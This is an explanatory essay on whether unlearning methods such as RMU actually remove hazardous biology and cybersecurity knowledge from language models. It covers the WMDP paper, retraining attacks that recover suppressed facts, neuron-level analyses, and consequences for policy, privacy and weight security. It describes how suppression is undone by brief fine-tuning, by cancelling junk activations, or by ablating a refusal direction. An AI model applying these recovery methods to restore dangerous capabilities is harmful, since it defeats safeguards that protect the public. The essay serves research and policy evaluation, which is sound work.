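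A virologist or security researcher with a good reason to use the deleted knowledge needs another way to get it. With rerouting, the developer can switch off the defense for them, but filtering leaves no complete model to offer them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the sensitive documents, which the filtered model could then read in its prompt. The model's ability to use dangerous information in its prompt, otherwise a weakness, becomes useful here, and the developer needs only one model.

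A database can supply facts, but it's a poor substitute for a skill that a model develops through long training, such as finding unknown flaws in a browser. To provide such a skill, the developer would have to build a second model, either from scratch or by continuing to train the filtered one on the missing material. A thief who stole the second model's weights would get all the dangerous knowledge that the developer had kept out of the first.

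## Whether calling suppression unlearning misleads

A defense that interrupts harmful output can work against users who can only write prompts, even if it is wrongly called "unlearning." But the name matters because officials and companies rely on such descriptions when they decide whether to publish a model's weights, how well to guard them and what further tests to demand. Whether the name is accurate depends on what harmful knowledge remains in the weights, not on how often attacks succeed.

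### What the WMDP paper claimed

The WMDP paper argued that jailbreaks cannot extract hazardous knowledge from an unlearned model because none is left. Li and colleagues described unlearning as "directly removing hazardous knowledge" before a provider makes a model available. They also wrote in a public announcement that CUT, an early method related to RMU, "removes hazardous knowledge".

They cited the failure of linear probes as evidence that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. At every layer of the model, they trained these simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the activations, using half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions for training and the other half for testing.

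Their claim about open models was much weaker. In the paper's discussion of limitations, they warned that malicious actors could "trivially" re-introduce unlearned information into a model with public weights. Even this warning implies that the information was gone, which their fine-tuning experiment doesn't establish. According to the main text, they fine-tuned on the harmless cybersecurity collection, but a figure caption names the hazardous one. If the text was harmless, the recovered knowledge was probably in the weights all along, but if it was hazardous, the model may have relearned some of that knowledge.

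### Why low scores and failed probes do not show deletion

Suppose the later layers of a model work like a lookup table that turns the activation (1, 0) into answer B and (0, 1) into answer D. RMU changes an earlier layer so that the two questions that used to produce these activations both produce (20, 20). The later layers then give the same letter for both questions, and over many questions that letter is right about a quarter of the time. The table hasn't changed, so anyone who restores the activation (1, 0) gets answer B again.

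A probe can fail on this model too, because it reads only what the model has computed. The model hasn't retrieved the answer before the lookup, and afterward the activations contain the result of looking up junk, so the answer is in the weights but never appears in an activation. Deeb and Roger (2024) make the same general point in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They add that people have jailbroken RMU models even though probes on those models performed poorly. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* gives more direct evidence, since cancelling the junk restored most of the lost biology score without training.

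A successful probe is more informative than a failed one because it shows that the information is present, whereas a failed probe may have missed it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* examines classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, that had been trained to forget some of their data. Many of these models seemed to have forgotten only because their final step no longer matched the features computed by earlier layers. A simple linear probe could still use those features to distinguish the categories well.

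### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a second world in which it was founded in 1949, and in which a developer trains a model and then makes it unlearn the date by the same procedure. If the procedure removes the date, nobody can tell from the final weights which world a model comes from. In their notation:

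I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, θ is the model's weights after training, and U(θ) is its weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A suppressed model doesn't meet this definition even if it never states the date, because someone could still work out the date from its weights.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

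1. They collect facts that are independent of one another, so that learning some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. They apply an unlearning method to all the facts.
3. They retrain the model on most of the facts, giving it the correct answers.
4. They ask about the facts they held back.

For example, they might retrain a model on the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980 and then ask when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. The first fact gives no hint about the second, so a model cannot pass merely by learning quickly. If the model now reliably answers such questions correctly, it must have kept the dates, and the retraining has only undone a general tendency not to use them. The test therefore avoids the problem that Rosati and colleagues raised about judging deletion by the speed of relearning.

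### Four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts. They divided each set into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with a different group held back and averaged the results.

They compared RMU with gradient difference, which makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text while training it normally on other text, and with a method that trains the model on incorrect answers. They wrote the facts as ordinary sentences for unlearning but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, since a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. Their main results cover unlearning that lowered accuracy on the knowledge to be kept by no more than 5%.

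| Facts | How the model had learned them | Result after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Years of major 20th-century events | Original training | Most accuracy recovered for all three methods |
| Academic questions from MMLU | Original training | Most accuracy recovered for all three methods |
| WMDP questions with little overlap | Original training | Most accuracy recovered for all three methods |
| Birth years of invented people | Additional fine-tuning | High recovery for RMU, low for the other two |

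Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, because many tested skills or relied on the same facts as other questions.

They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For facts from the original training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. This measure slightly overstates how much the attacker recovered, because random guessing would get 25% of the questions right. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, for example, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the attacker would have recovered only 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or 80%. Even so, most of the information would still have been in the weights.

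Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining brought back many of the dates. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

To check that their test could detect hidden knowledge, they built a model that they knew contained it. They taught the model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they suppressed some of these birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining the model on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

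Roger concluded that current unlearning techniques are much closer to refusal training than to removing information. This fairly describes what they leave in the weights, but their mechanisms can differ from that of refusal training. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tests models produced by six methods on WMDP biology for a direction in the activations that controls refusal. Only one model had a clean direction, and cancelling it reduced that model's refusal rate from 98% to 0%. Most of the other models probably suppress their knowledge in some other way.

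### The corrected birthdays

Deeb and Roger had to correct one of their results. In the first version of their paper, retraining also recovered the invented birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. Once they replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the birthdays that gradient difference or training on incorrect answers had suppressed.

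The recovery rate for those two methods was below 35%. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of them, as the model in the hidden-knowledge experiment did, the two methods left little knowledge that the test could detect. RMU still had a high recovery rate.

The correction makes the test more credible in one respect, because it shows that an unlearning method can pass. It also makes results from invented facts harder to apply to real ones. Developers often add invented facts by fine-tuning a finished model, and Deeb and Roger suspect that this changes the model only superficially, which would make the changes easier to reverse. A method could then do well on invented facts and fail on facts from the original training.

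A reader suggested instead that random birthdays are easy to remove because the model has to memorize each one separately. Roger found this plausible but pointed out that the historical dates also seem unrelated to one another. If memorizing facts separately made them easier to remove, the dates should have been harder to recover than the WMDP or MMLU facts, but they were not. The evidence comes from only one set of invented facts, so it doesn't establish which explanation is right.

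### Whether the test is too strict

When Roger presented the work online, a commenter objected that a model might fail the test even after perfect deletion. Removing everything about Harry Potter, for example, might leave a hole of exactly the right shape for a little training on Harry Potter to restore the rest. Retraining would then seem to uncover hidden knowledge that had in fact been deleted.

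Roger doubted that this made the test too strict. He replied that if a little training can recover the missing facts from the gap they left, a developer has no good reason to think an attacker couldn't do the same.

The paper's definition supports him. If the shape of the hole reveals that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949, then a different answer would have produced different weights, so the weights still contain the information in an unusual form. The objection is stronger for connected knowledge, such as the plot of a novel, where learning some facts helps a reader infer others. Deeb and Roger exclude such material by requiring independent facts, so their test also can't establish whether a developer has removed a skill such as programming.

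The test can also be too lenient. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The password model described earlier could also pass the test. Passing is good evidence of removal but not proof, while failing is strong evidence that the information remains, provided the facts are independent.

### Looking for what hides the knowledge

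Newer work tries to observe inside the model whether knowledge has been hidden or removed. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measure each neuron's influence on the probability of the answer the model is supposed to forget. They multiply the neuron's activation by the rate at which the probability changes with that activation. A negative result means the neuron makes the answer less likely.

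Suppose one neuron has an influence of +3 on the correct answer. Removing the knowledge should bring this towards zero. A method could instead leave it at +3 and give another neuron an influence of −5. The model would stop giving the answer either way, but in the second case weakening the other neuron would bring the answer back. Yang and colleagues found that most methods increased negative influence more than they reduced positive influence. They call the neurons that add this negative influence "spurious unlearning neurons".

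They then designed a method called SSIUU, which adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever negative influence grows. This pushes the training to reduce the positive influence instead. They tested it on facts about celebrities, which the models had learned in their original training. A three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 answered 91.9% of these questions correctly before unlearning and none of the tested ones afterwards. Further training had the following effect on facts that were not in the new training data:

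| Method | Retrained on 10% of the forgotten facts | Retrained on 30% | Trained on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most useful, because SSIUU is gradient difference with the added penalty. The large improvement suggests that preventing the growth of negative influence helps remove facts. But several of the published percentages match simple fractions, such as 10/19 for RMU's 52.6%, so the samples were probably small. On another model, Qwen 2.5, SSIUU's score rose to 29.4% after retraining on 30% of the facts, so some of the knowledge may have survived.

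Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ask where an unlearning method changes a model. For each weight, they calculate how steeply the model's prediction error on a text changes with that weight, then square this value and average it over many texts. Suppose the averages for two weights change from (4, 1) to (3, 1) after unlearning. The change has length 1 and the original vector has length √17, or about 4.1, so the relative change is about 24%.

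Ataee and Triantafillou measure this change separately for hazardous text, harmless text from the same field, and general text from Wikipedia. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the changes were 7.05%, 6.04% and 0.24%. They classify this as partially localized because RMU affected hazardous text most. But the uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. On Zephyr-7B, RMU affected harmless text from the same field at least as much as hazardous text, and on the much larger Qwen3-32B it caused almost no measurable change.

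These measurements help show how selective an unlearning method is. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that the measurements don't show whether the knowledge has been removed, because removal, suppression and rerouting can all change a model's sensitivity to its weights. In a separate relearning test on Llama-3.1-8B, the RMU model regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP.

Models treated with three other methods regained at most about one point, but measurements on general text show that these methods had badly damaged the models' general abilities. A simpler explanation than deletion of the hazardous knowledge is that the models no longer worked well enough to relearn much. Resistance to relearning is therefore good evidence of deletion only if the model still works normally on other subjects.

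### What an official might wrongly infer

Li and colleagues suggested that officials could use WMDP as a "risk marker". A model above some threshold would then receive closer examination, for example by biosecurity specialists. If the threshold were 50% on the biology questions, Yi-34B would exceed it with a score of 75.3%, but RMU would lower the score to 30.7% and the model would skip the closer examination. Skipping it might be reasonable for a closed model with other safeguards, but would be a mistake for an open model, because a little fine-tuning can restore most of the lost score. Officials could avoid this mistake by requiring a second score after a short fine-tuning run.

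Calling suppression "unlearning" could also affect security decisions. If a company reports that its model has unlearned how to make pathogens, an official may see less reason to guard the weights against theft. But if the knowledge was only suppressed, anyone who steals the weights also gets the knowledge.

The difference also matters for privacy. According to Li and colleagues, interest in machine unlearning originally grew out of privacy regulation. A person who asks a company to erase her date of birth may care whether the company still holds it, even if its chatbot never reveals it. These experiments do not settle the legal question of whether a model's weights count as holding personal data. But the birthday experiment gives a reason for caution, because a company could show that a method removes invented birthdays it had added by fine-tuning, and then apply that method to real people's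 details from the original training data, where it might only suppress them.

A law that required "unlearning" without defining it would have a similar problem, since a developer might comply by doing 20 minutes of rerouting. That might be enough if the lawmakers wanted to stop ordinary users from getting certain answers, but not if they wanted the knowledge gone from models that anyone can download.

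Officials can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that real deletion guarantees safe outputs. Bogen and colleagues' point about Spiderman applies here, because a model can use related data that remains to produce something close to the deleted material. A requirement that describes the outcome, such as which attacks a model must withstand and which data a company must no longer hold, would make both mistakes less likely.

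### Replies to the complaint about the name

Defenders can point out that researchers in the field have already accepted much of this criticism. Zou, a co-author of the WMDP paper, called the later method "circuit breaking", and another co-author publicly doubted that RMU should count as unlearning. Accusing them of hiding the problem would be unfair.

Despite their caution, other people still use the word in different ways. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* includes rerouting among its eight unlearning techniques. Ataee and Triantafillou say in one passage that unlearning methods remove knowledge and in another that they suppress it. They also adopt a newer distinction between "untraining", which removes the influence of particular training texts, and "unlearning", which removes a wider concept or ability. This distinction helps specify what a developer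 wants to remove, but it doesn't show whether the removal worked.

Another reply is that the label matters little if researchers state which attackers they have in mind. Li and colleagues did so in the body of their paper, so a careful reader would know that RMU wasn't meant to protect open models, but they left this restriction out of the abstract. Describing the attacker also doesn't make a false claim about the weights true. A model may rarely give hazardous answers to users who can only write prompts and still contain the hazardous knowledge, as the evidence indicates for RMU.

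Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers state whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to access, and test claims of removal with attacks that try to recover the information. In their view, a model could in principle resist jailbreaks while keeping the information, but such resistance is hard to measure and researchers have often overestimated it.

A developer could follow this advice in a sentence or two. For the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the developer could report the biology score before unlearning, after unlearning, and after someone with the weights has fine-tuned the model on ten general biology examples. Readers could then judge the defense without knowing what the developer means by "unlearning".
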